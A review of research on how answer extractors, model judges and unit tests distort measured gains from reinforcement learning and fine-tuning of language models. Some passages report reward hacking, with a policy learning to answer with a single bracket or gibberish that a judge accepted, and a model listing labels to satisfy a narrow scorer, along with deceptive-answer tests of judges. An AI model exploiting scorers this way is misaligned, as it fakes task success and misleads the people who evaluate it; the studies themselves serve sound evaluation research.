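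The judges were much less precise on the rejected responses. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model accepted 59 per cent of the correct answers in that group, but 21 per cent of the answers it accepted were wrong. The best judge, a small model trained for the purpose, accepted 86 per cent of the correct answers, and 10 per cent of the answers it accepted were wrong.

### A judge that accepted a single bracket

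Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards from these scorers. The model averaged 55.0 per cent across six mathematics benchmarks when they used Math-Verify alone, and 57.3 per cent when they added an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as a judge.

The researchers then fine-tuned the same DeepSeek model to check answers, expecting a better judge to help further. On responses that Math-Verify had rejected, its recall rose from 49 to 62 per cent and its precision from 68 to 73 per cent. But the model trained with this judge peaked at 55.6 per cent on the benchmarks, barely above the result for rules alone.

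After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's estimate of the share of correct answers fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or with long gibberish, and the judge that provided the reward accepted both. Performance eventually collapsed. The judge had been more accurate on ordinary responses, but few of those were this kind of nonsense.

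Huang and colleagues tested how common this weakness was by giving several judges 13 kinds of deceptive answer. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted up to 77.9 per cent of one kind, which gave an explanation instead of an answer. The discriminative judge xVerify-3B accepted no more than 1.1 per cent of any kind in the main results. When they used xVerify-3B in training, its reward stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout.

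Larger judges usually did better, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted at most 1.3 per cent of the deceptive answers in the same results. But Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which the same model accepted an average of 66.8 per cent of responses consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. A low acceptance rate on one set of deceptive answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge will reject other kinds.

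### Judges that reject correct answers

Some model-based scorers reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. AceMath-7B-RM is a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score that a cut-off can turn into a verdict. According to Gupta and Joshi, it accepted 2.0 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 39.2 per cent of correct ones, giving a J of about 0.59. Researchers had made the wrong answers by corrupting correct responses, and these errors may have been easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

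Human labels give a firmer basis for comparison. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 3,989 university- and competition-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology for *VerifyBench*. The reasoning model QwQ-32B answered them, and subject experts marked the answers. Many correct answers differed in form from the reference, such as "sodium chloride" for NaCl.

In mathematics, the four xVerify judges, trained to check answers, accepted only 54 to 65 per cent of correct responses, while Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, accepted 92 per cent. But Qwen2.5-7B had a slightly lower overall accuracy, 78 per cent compared with 80 to 83 per cent for the xVerify judges, so it must have accepted many more wrong answers.

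The direction of the error could also change with the settings. These results came from judges limited to eight tokens of output, barely enough for a verdict. When Li and colleagues allowed up to 4,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 48 per cent of the correct mathematics answers, but its overall accuracy stayed at 78 per cent because it also rejected many more wrong answers. In the published tables, the recall figures for two xVerify models are swapped between settings, which suggests a labelling error, so small differences between judges deserve little weight.

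Judges differ more in accuracy on hard items. Gupta and Joshi report that general models lose about 20 percentage points of accuracy on these items, while the best systems lose about 8.

Judges that don't see a reference answer can also err because they must work out for themselves whether the response is right. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, such a judge accepted 32 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model and 83 per cent from a strong one. If two checkpoints had the same true accuracy of 60 per cent but their wrong answers were accepted at these two rates, their measured scores would differ by about 20 points. Using several judges only partly helps, since different models often make the same mistakes.

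### What decides the direction of the error

Gupta and Joshi argue that whether a scorer tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it uses rules, tests or a model. The audits of unit tests support this. HumanEval's short, hand-written tests mainly err by accepting wrong programs. Developers wrote the tests in SWE-bench to confirm that their own changes worked and had no reason to allow for other solutions. OpenAI points out that such tests can be too strict and reject correct code written by someone else.

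Tests written by language models can also reject correct work. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write extra tests that would block the wrong patches found in the audit. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the reference patch. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of what the documentation described.

A model judge often approved new tests that did not work. Rajan checked 61 approvals by running each test on both the reference patch and the wrong patch, and found that the judge was right in 31 of them.

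A scorer with no logical errors can still check the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi describe a reasoning benchmark in which models had to find a rule that explained a set of labelled examples. The scorer checked only whether the answer produced the right labels, and after reinforcement learning, one model listed the labels instead of giving a rule on up to 74 per cent of the hard tasks.

Proof checkers have a similar limit. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the original problem. An audit of five benchmarks found some formal statements that were trivially true, so a model could earn credit without solving the problem. It also found others that no correct reasoning could prove.

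## How much of the reported gain from reinforcement learning comes from the scorer?

Reinforcement learning tends to change a scorer's error rates between checkpoints because it rewards the policy for putting answers where the scorer can extract them, which the starting model was not trained to do. It is hard to tell how large this effect is in published results because many papers report only final scores.

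### Starting scores that looked too low

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), an essay by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, examines seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Some had reported large gains from weak training signals, such as a single example problem, the model's own confidence or random rewards. The essay compares the score each paper reported for its starting model with that model's score in Alibaba's official release or in a standardised evaluation that Prabhu had co-authored. Most of the papers had reported a much lower score for the starting model. In quite a few cases, even the trained model's reported score was below the starting model's score in the official release or standardised evaluation.

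For example, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49 per cent on MATH-500 before training, whereas the standardised evaluation gave it 64.3 per cent and two other reinforcement-learning papers gave it 63.6 and 64.8 per cent. The abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, as Chandak and colleagues quote it, reports a gain of 28.8 points from rewards based on correct reference answers and 16.4 points from rewarding the format of an answer regardless of its content. Adding 16.4 points to 49 gives about 65 per cent, so training on format alone may have brought the model only to the score that a standard evaluation gives it without training. Measured from 64.3 per cent, the 28.8-point gain would shrink to about 13.5 points.

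This arithmetic assumes that the trained model's score was accurate. A reader objected in the comments on the essay that a better evaluation might add 15 points to both checkpoints' scores and leave the gain unchanged. The three agreed that someone should ideally evaluate both checkpoints the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained weights weren't public. The reader then suggested a narrower conclusion, which seems right: the papers give too little evidence for confidence in their claims, but the essay doesn't show that the claims are false.

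Faulty answer extraction is only one possible cause of a low starting score. Chandak and colleagues also suggest an unsuitable sampling temperature, a short response limit or a prompt without solved examples, and comparing the scores can't separate the effects of these causes.

The standardised evaluation partly addresses the reader's objection, because it tested trained models as well as starting ones. Most of the reinforcement-learning methods it covered brought only modest gains, far below the published ones. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, note that these results depended on the starting model. Reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve models already fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning, but it helped base models a great deal. They suspect that base models start low partly because they are unfamiliar with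 the task, so even a careful re-evaluation may count learning the format as learning mathematics.

### The same answers in a different place

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured the scorer's contribution directly, using models with public weights that were trained from base models by reinforcement learning alone, without supervised fine-tuning. Lyu collected responses from each trained model and its base model, then scored the same responses with extractors copied from public evaluation code and with a new extractor written for the study. The new extractor accepts an answer wherever the model states it explicitly, for example in a box, after "the answer is" or on a line of its own.

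One of the questions came from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, and asked for a runner's average speed. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that looks only in boxes gives credit only to the trained model. Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the choice of extractor changed the measured gain from large to slightly negative:

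| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain from training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | Last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last box | +30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |
| Lyu's new extractor | Box or an answer stated in the text | +9.8 |

Lyu defines the format gain as the part of a reported gain that disappears under the new extractor. For the box-only extractors in the table, the gain is 30.6 under the copied extractors and 9.8 under the new one, so format accounts for 68 per cent of it. This probably understates the format share, because the new extractor missed some of the base model's answers that Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found. Most of those were written out in full on their own line, such as "B) The dog becomes ill, and the tapeworm benefits."

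Lyu then combined results from ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. All three lie outside the mathematics the models had trained on, so researchers often treat a gain on them as a sign that reasoning skills have transferred. The average gain was 22.5 points with the copied extractors but 4.0 with the new one. Format therefore accounted for 82 per cent of the reported gain (95 per cent confidence interval, 77 to 87 per cent).

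The result covers four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models from the related releases SimpleRL-Zoo and SimpleRL-Zero. Lyu used only comparisons where the reported gain was clearly positive and the new extractor could extract answers from both models at similar rates. Including every comparison with a non-zero gain lowered the share to 75 per cent.

This happened because training changed where the models wrote their answers. Among multiple-choice responses with a readable answer, 26.6 per cent of the base models' contained a box, compared with 58.3 per cent of the trained models'. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both kinds of model boxed at least 96 per cent of their readable answers, and the box-only extractors showed almost no format gain. A scorer with a narrow rule is therefore harmless when both checkpoints already follow the rule.

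Lyu wrote the new extractor, so the extractor itself could have produced the result. To check, Lyu had two language models read 2,720 of the responses and a third settle disagreements. None of the three saw the answer key or the name of the model that had written a response, and no person read the responses. The models' readings put the format share at 77 per cent. They agreed with the new extractor on 98.6 per cent of the responses in which it had found an answer, but in about a tenth of all the responses the models found an answer and the extractor did not. More of those answers were correct for the trained models, so the models' readings showed a larger real gain from training than the extractor had.

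The share of the reported gain that came from the scorer also depended on the prompt. It was 79 per cent when the prompt included an instruction to box the answer and 86 per cent when it didn't. For one pair on MMLU, the share was 86 and 88 per cent under the two main prompts but only 31 per cent under a different wording used in a pilot. With the pilot wording, the new extractor couldn't read an answer in 45 per cent of the base model's responses, so learning to state any answer counted as a real gain.

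These figures don't measure how much of any published gain was due to format, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks that their developers don't use them for. The developers of SimpleRL-Zoo used a script based on Qwen2.5-Math's code, which also looks for letters in the text. With that extractor, the format share was 56 per cent, compared with 83 and 85 per cent with the box-only ones. The same problem could still be common in published work. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases and found 17 multiple-choice results from outside the training domain, at least 13 of which relied on extracting an answer from generated text.

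### Strict and lenient scores during training

Format can also account for most of a gain in mathematics if the starting model doesn't use the format the scorer requires. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained several small models on GSM8K with a prompt and a reward that both required four hash signs before the answer. They then scored each model's responses to the 1,319 test problems twice. The strict scorer took the first number after the hash signs. The lenient scorer did the same but, if there was none, took the last number in the response.

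| Model | Strict score before (%) | Strict score after (%) | Strict gain (points) | Lenient gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1 | 75.4 | +64.3 | +4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2 | 41.5 | +31.3 | +5.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6 | 85.4 | +19.8 | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 | 91.6 | +13.9 | −0.2 |

Under lenient scoring, 93 per cent of Qwen2.5-1.5B's gain in strict score disappeared, as did 84 per cent of SmolLM2's. Much of Qwen's gain also did not require training, since rewording the prompt raised the untrained model's strict score from 11.1 to 54.4 per cent.

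Chang and colleagues also repeated the training with a reward for correct answers that didn't require the hash signs. Averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B's gain under strict scoring fell from 62.7 points to 7.3. SmolLM2's gain of 31.2 points became a loss of 0.8. This is good evidence that the large gains under strict scoring came from the format requirement in the reward.

A lenient scorer can be wrong too, so the study also used human judgements. Two people examined 625 responses from three experiments. They recorded the answer each response settled on before they saw the reference, then judged whether it was correct. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, the estimated gain in correct answers was between 2.1 and 4.8 points, depending on how the unclear responses were counted. The sample was too small to show that this gain was real, since the 95 per cent interval ran from −27 to +30 points. But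 the gain under the strict scorer was 64 points. The gap between the two gains was at least 34 points, even at the bottom of its interval, so the strict scorer overstated the improvement by more than half of the reported gain.

Lenient scoring can miss real errors. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to put its final answer after hash signs gave 500 responses on MATH-500, and 67 of them had the correct value in a box but a wrong value after the hash signs. In one, the model derived −50 and then reported 50. A lenient scorer that looks in the box would accept these responses, but a program that reads the answer after the hash signs would get the wrong number.

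Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, show how the two scores can change as training continues. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a reward that required a correct number inside an answer tag or a box. Their strict scorer applied the same rule, and their lenient scorer ignored the format. They also recorded how many responses used the tag or box at all, whether or not the answer was correct:

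| Training run | Strict (%) | Lenient (%) | Uses the tag or box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter run, before | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Shorter run, after | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |
| Longer run, before | 5.0 | 30.0 | 10.8 |
| Longer run, after | 40.8 | 40.8 | 98.3 |

In the longer run, which added 2,000 training steps, the strict score rose by 35.8 points and the lenient score by 10.8. About 70 per cent of the strict gain therefore came from format. Du and colleagues call the other 10.8 points a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The confidence intervals for the shorter run correspond to 120 responses. If the longer run used the same number, the lenient scorer marked 36 answers correct before training and 49 after, a difference too small to rule out chance with much confidence.

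They also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks it into features that people can often interpret. The features that training strengthened mostly corresponded to line breaks, the start of a new reasoning step, LaTeX markers and arithmetic symbols. About 86 per cent of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps. When the researchers boosted these features in the untrained model, its strict score rose from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, slightly above the score after the shorter run. Its lenient score rose from 27.5 to 33.3 per cent, which is within the margin of error. The model therefore seems to learn the format quickly and to improve its reasoning, if at all, more slowly.

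### Rewarding the format alone

Researchers can also estimate the effect of format by training a second copy of the model with a reward for format alone, which it earns by putting any answer in a box, even a wrong one. If this produces almost the same gain as a reward for correct answers, checking correctness contributed little. This method is less precise than re-scoring stored responses, because training can change more than the position of the answer. For example, a model that learns to finish with a box may also ramble less and reach the length limit less often, and so solve more problems.

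Lyu cites a 13.8-point gain on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from the format reward in *Spurious Rewards*, but the abstract that Chandak and colleagues quoted gives 16.4 points. According to Gupta and Joshi, rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points. Using Lyu's figure, the format reward alone produced about half of that gain, and rewarding correct answers raised the score by about 15 points more than the format reward did.

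The scorer may account for a larger share of the gain when a model is trained on a single example. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent by training on one problem, which matched their result with 1,209 problems. Almost every problem they tried brought a gain of 30 points or more. It would be surprising if one problem could teach a model that much mathematics, and Wang and colleagues think that correcting the starting model's format produced much of the improvement with some examples and a large part of the gain from the full training set. Lyu reports that a reward for format alone recovered most of the one-example gain.

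One of the successful examples had an inexact reference answer. The problem asked for the speed of the wind on a sail. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the stored answer was 12.8. The untrained model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8 per cent of 128 attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3 per cent. It could usually carry out every step before the final cube root, so it had little to learn about solving the problem. However, Wang and colleagues make an exception for this example and don't attribute its effect mainly to format.

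A third set of results comes from Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. Their method, RENT, rewards a model for being confident in its response and never checks whether the answer is correct. They compared it with a format-only reward to find out whether it was merely teaching the model to use boxes. The MATH-500 scores were:

| Model (instruction-following version) | Before (%) | Format reward (%) | RENT (%) |
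|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14.7 | 15.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6 | 53.3 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.8 | 55.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 74.4 | 75.6 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.2 | 77.4 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 |

The format reward recovered between 14 and 20 per cent of RENT's gain for four of the models, but 71 per cent for Llama and 81 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All six had already learned to follow instructions, so they probably had less to learn about format than the base models used in other studies. On GSM8K, the format reward did slightly better than RENT for three of the six.

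RENT raised scores more than the format reward for boxed answers did, but this doesn't show that rewards for correct answers would do the same. Except on GSM8K, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained each model on the test questions, though without the reference answers, so RENT's lead might be smaller on new questions.

### Random rewards and rival explanations

*Spurious Rewards* claims that random rewards, which contain no information about correctness or format, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Gupta and Joshi report that the effect largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

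They describe three competing explanations:

- **Clipping.** Training algorithms limit how far a single update can change the probability of each token. With random rewards, this limit can favour what the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that would mean reasoning in the style of computer code, which may help it with mathematics.
- **Contamination.** The model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of such problems, only correct rewards brought stable gains.
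- **Model strength.** Some researchers argue that clipping has too small an effect to teach the model anything, and that strong models can benefit from random rewards even if they don't belong to the Qwen family.

Later work hasn't settled the dispute. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends the contamination account, hypothesising that uninformative rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. In the RENT experiments, random rewards and the format reward gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identical scores on MATH-500 (77.4 per cent) and AIME 2024 (15.6 per cent). One possible explanation is that random rewards mostly improved the format, but Prabhudesai and colleagues didn't test this.

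Contamination, clipping and unequal budgets are separate from scoring errors because none of them depends on which scorer marks a given set of responses. A memorised answer is still correct, so an accurate scorer will accept it. Clipping may explain why training changes a model, but not why two scorers mark the same responses differently. Budgets are unequal when a paper allows the trained model more attempts or longer responses than the starting model. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that several well-known gains shrink or disappear once the budgets match. They also found that training can make a model attempt more questions. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 factual questions without an extractable answer, while DeepSeek-R1 left 81. Lyu, Chang and colleagues kept all of these factors fixed by re-scoring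 the same responses, so the difference in results between scorers must come from the scoring. The gain that remains under the more lenient scorer could still include memorised answers.

### Gains that remain when format is controlled

Wang and Heckel tried to remove the advantage of familiarity by giving every model the same extra training before the test. They trained each model first on a single problem with a known answer, then on the benchmark's questions without their reference answers. In the second stage, they rewarded the answer the model gave most often across 32 attempts.

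Without the extra training, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B already fine-tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27.07 points above the base model, but with it the gap almost disappeared. In a similar test with a small Llama model on MATH-500, the base model originally scored 0.6 per cent and the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 50.0 per cent. After the extra training, they scored 40.5 and 46.3 per cent, reducing the gap from 49.4 points to 5.75.

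The lost ground cannot all be attributed to the scorer. The extra training changed the models' weights, and it may have made the base model better at mathematics as well as at presenting answers. The original scores also came from other papers, which may explain why the trained Llama model appeared to get worse. To check whether the models were merely adapting to particular test questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were very close.

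DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept a clear advantage over the base model after the extra training. Wang and Heckel conclude that imitating a strong teacher can improve reasoning beyond what familiarity with the task explains. This is evidence of a real gain from imitation, not from reinforcement learning.

Putting solved examples in the prompt is an easier control. In one comparison by Du and colleagues, they raised the starting model's GSM8K score from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent, almost matching the 76.0 per cent that the trained model scored without examples. On MATH-500, examples raised the starting model's score only from 36.0 to 45.2 per cent, while the trained model scored 61.4 per cent without them. Part of this gap of about 16 points could come from the prompt rather than from training, because the examples lowered the trained model's score to 45.0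 per cent and may have limited the starting model's score too.

The gains Chang and colleagues measured with lenient scoring are more certain. The 95 per cent intervals were about 2 to 7 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3 to 8 points for SmolLM2. When scored with Math-Verify, the same two models gained about 4 points, and OLMo-2-7B gained between 3.5 and 4.4 points across three training runs.

The clearest exception to the pattern of format gains comes from a larger model. Lyu tested Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Lyu had declared in advance that if format accounted for less than 40 per cent of the gain, the main finding would be limited to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Format accounted for 2.1 per cent, with an interval from −18.5 to 19.9 per cent, so nearly all of the reported gain remained under the new extractor. Lyu can't say whether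 the difference came from the model's size, the training method or the base model. But the 32-billion-parameter base model already boxed nearly every answer when the prompt asked for it, so training had little room to improve its formatting.

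## How do scoring errors distort comparisons before and after fine-tuning?

Scoring errors are especially likely to affect supervised fine-tuning because the model learns to copy how long its training examples are, where they put the answer and when they stop. Each of these can change t, the share of correct answers that the scorer accepts, even if the model solves no more problems than before.

Reinforcement learning usually pushes these habits towards the scorer's rules, but supervised fine-tuning doesn't use those rules. Instead, t goes up if the training examples happen to end the way the scorer expects, and can go down if they don't.

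### Gains and losses from the format of the examples

*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) tested small models on multiple-choice questions about Bangladeshi law. Fine-tuning taught the models to write the answer line that the prompt required. On the same 398 questions, one model's gain from fine-tuning was 50.0, 20.9 or 3.0 points, depending on the scoring method. Another model, Gemma-4-E2B, gained 10.1 points when scored by a parser that required the exact line, but lost 2.5 points when its choice among A, B, C and D was scored directly, without a parser.

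Before training, the model in *EvE* scored 27.9 per cent on GSM8K under strict scoring and 73.5 per cent under flexible scoring, because it rarely wrote the four hash signs that strict scoring requires before the final answer. Training could therefore raise the strict score by about 45 points by teaching the model this format, without making it any better at maths.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found that scoring errors can produce both apparent gains and apparent losses after fine-tuning. Its models had to put their answer to an arithmetic problem inside a tag, but they often began by copying the tag from the instructions, including the placeholder word EXPRESSION. The strict rule stopped there and marked the response wrong, while a more lenient rule let the model continue to its real answer. Instruction tuning cut one model's copying from 52 to 35 per cent of responses, and its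 strict score rose from 13.8 to 26.3 per cent. Training another model on answers alone raised copying from 59 to 81 per cent, and its strict score fell from 26.3 to 10.9 per cent. Both models' lenient scores stayed level.

Scoring errors hardly affect some comparisons. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) calculated accuracy twice, once counting unreadable responses as wrong and once leaving them out. In both calculations, the original model scored 51.9 per cent and the best configuration scored 79.8 per cent. The parser found an answer to at least 695 of the 697 questions in every configuration, so failed parses could not have produced the gain. Answers the parser misread could still have contributed, since both calculations would include them.

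### A false gain of 29.8 points

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned four models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Nvidia to reason in Greek. They describe six faults in their evaluation, four of which led them to write up findings they later withdrew.

A parser error caused the largest false finding. The prompt asked the model to write "The answer is" and a letter on a new line, but the parser searched the whole response and took the last option mentioned. This gave terse models an advantage over those that went on to discuss the other options. Fine-tuning had made some models much terser. In one comparison, the median length of reasoning fell from 1,010 words in the original Qwen model to 150 in a fine-tuned version.

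On one test, the parser scored the fine-tuned model 29.8 points higher than the model before fine-tuning. The difference was 18 standard errors from zero, so a significance test would not have revealed the error. The advantage disappeared when Kirouane and Petrocheilos made the parser read the requested line first and search the rest of the response only if that line was missing. They don't report the exact remaining difference.

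### Responses without the answer line

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also began to report the share of responses without the requested line, which revealed a distortion in the opposite direction. Their fine-tuned models often left the line out, so the parser had to fall back on looser matching. For the Qwen model released after fine-tuning, much of the apparent loss of accuracy came from these responses:

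| Greek test | All responses, before → after (%) | Responses with the line, before → after (%) | Line missing after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 92.9 → 83.3 | 96.0 → 95.8 | 18.2 |
| Commonsense | 82.4 → 75.8 | 82.8 → 78.8 | 22.9 |
| Logic | 42.6 → 37.3 | 42.7 → 39.5 | 46.3 |

On maths, the loss shrinks from 9.6 points to 0.2 among responses that include the line. This probably overstates how much of the loss is due to the scorer if the model left out the line more often on hard questions, because the remaining questions would then be easier. On commonsense and logic, more than half of the loss remains among responses that include the line.

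OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was affected more, leaving out the answer line in 70.2 per cent of its responses after fine-tuning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained it with short examples of the line making up 2 per cent of the training data, and the share fell to 26 per cent. Accuracy on maths rose from 74.6 to 78.6 per cent, still well below the original model's 90.7. On commonsense, the share of missing lines fell from 83.5 to 25.7 per cent, but accuracy slipped from 53.7 to 53.3 per cent, compared with 63.2 for the original model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the low score before retraining almost entirely to format, which is hard to reconcile with the commonsense result.

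The paper also attributes a loss of about 7 points on a separate set of general tests to format, and the repair recovered most of that loss. But those tests compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, without using a parser, so the repair must have changed more than how easily a parser could find the answer.

How often a model leaves out the answer line can also change by chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the examples and some starting values. The average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent, and the model left out the answer line in 10, 41 and 3 per cent of responses. A single comparison before and after fine-tuning may therefore include a scoring effect that would not recur if the developer repeated the training.

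Later reinforcement learning, with a reward that included the answer line, cut the Qwen model's share of missing answer lines from 24.1 to 2.5 per cent.

### Other faults in the Greek evaluation

In an earlier comparison, all 12 fine-tuned models scored lower than the original on commonsense questions, with a deficit of 3.0 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then repeated the same 300 questions but asked for only a letter as the answer. The deficit became a lead of 1.7 points, or only five questions, so they withdrew the claim that fine-tuning had damaged commonsense. The result suggests that the models kept the knowledge, but they may still have become worse at using it in a long response. The same prompt was useless for logic, because the original model scored 29.6 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

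Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a number parser that followed English conventions. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, so the parser read 114.200 as 114.2 instead of 114,200. It wrongly rejected five of the six answers that one fine-tuned model wrote this way. These were 0.45 per cent of the maths responses, too few to affect any conclusion. The parser could also have accepted a wrong answer, since it read 3,5 as 35. The researchers noticed the fault only when they reviewed the code for use as a reward.

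A model judge marked 23 of 58 Greek responses from the fine-tuned Gpt-OSS as grammatical, compared with 32 of 57 from the original. The fine-tuned responses began with a stray formatting marker, which the judge treated as ungrammatical Greek. With the marker removed, the count rose to 40, which put the fine-tuned model ahead of the original.

The test questions had two further faults. In one logic test, 175 of 450 questions shared a run of 13 words with the training data, and removing them changed the models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. In maths, the commercial model family that translated most of the questions into Greek had also written training examples. The original Qwen model scored 95.6 per cent on questions translated by people and 90.7 per cent on those translated by machine, while the fine-tuned versions did slightly better on the machine translations. One fine-tuned model led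 the original by 0.6 points on all the questions but trailed it by 1.1 points on the human translations alone.

The last fault was a default setting that turned off the models' reasoning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos caught it before publication because the share of one model's responses that lacked the answer line had fallen from 24 per cent to 1.1 per cent. They rescored the old responses and got 24.1 per cent, so they concluded that the problem was in the new responses.

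### A model that answered and kept writing

A model that keeps writing after its answer can lose marks for the extra text. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) continued the pre-training of a Baidu model on another 200 billion tokens of text. Scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks, but the score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 47.27 to 25.14 per cent. They traced this apparent collapse in reasoning to the model's failure to stop after its answer. Continued pre-training differs from fine-tuning on example responses, but the same error can distort a comparison of checkpoints in either case.

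The fall was large even on questions with a short list of possible answers, such as yes or no. Li and colleagues therefore audited the model's predictions on all 5,545 of these questions, comparing the full responses with the text that the parser extracted for matching. The extracts had a median length of 3 characters for the earlier checkpoint, which the paper calls "warm-start", and 96 for the later one, confusingly called "base". A tenth of the later checkpoint's extracts exceeded 1,900 characters.

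Many of these long extracts began with the reference answer. In one, the model answered "Yes." and then produced the web address and title of a page about calculating investment returns, so exact matching rejected the whole string. About 60 per cent of the unwanted text started with the marker that opens a web document in Baidu's training data.

The model had not learned to stop because of an error in the training code. The data contained an end-of-text token between documents, but the code left that token out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The model saw the token but received no training to produce it. Li and colleagues repeated the continued pre-training with the same data and settings, and included the token in the loss:

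| | Earlier checkpoint | Later, end token left out | Later, end token included |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH score (%) | 47.27 | 25.14 | 66.44 |
| Extract starts with the reference answer (%) | 50.39 | 69.25 | 69.31 |
| Share of those that the scorer accepts (%) | 99.82 | 37.34 | 99.69 |

The last two rows cover only the audited questions. If we count an extract as correct when it starts with the reference, these rows give a and t in the formula for measured accuracy. The rise in a from 50.39 to 69.25 per cent would have added 18.8 points to the score on these questions, but the fall in t subtracted 43.3. The measured score therefore fell by 24.4 points, even though the model had become considerably better at the task.

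An extracted answer can start with the reference answer and still be wrong. In one example from Li and colleagues, the reference was (A) and the model answered "(A) and (B)". Such cases were probably rare, because the repaired model would have made similar mistakes, and only 0.31 per cent of its matching extracts had anything after the reference.

The missing end token may have affected other scores without anyone noticing. On HumanEval, the original continued training raised the score from 28.05 to 32.32 per cent, which looked like a normal improvement, but the score was 42.07 per cent with the end token included. Li and colleagues didn't audit the HumanEval responses, so trailing text is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the difference.

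### Does stopping cleanly deserve credit?

It is useful for a model to stop once it has answered, because every unnecessary token takes time and money. If a developer plans to deploy the model as it is, a test that fails it for continuing past its answer measures something users will notice.

But people read BBH as a test of reasoning, and the later checkpoint reasoned better than the earlier one. A developer who trusted the score might have discarded the later checkpoint or added training data to restore an ability it hadn't lost. The penalty makes even less sense for a model that will be instruction-tuned before anyone uses it, since that training normally teaches a model to end its responses.

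Cutting off the extra text before scoring can fix these errors, but only if the cut is in the right place. A rule that kept only the first option would accept "(A) and (B)" when the reference was (A), and would also credit a first answer that the model later corrected. Cutting at the document marker avoids both problems, though it would have fixed only about 60 per cent of the cases in the audit. As with other format failures, it is best to report the share of run-on responses separately from accuracy.

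### Refusals before and after fine-tuning

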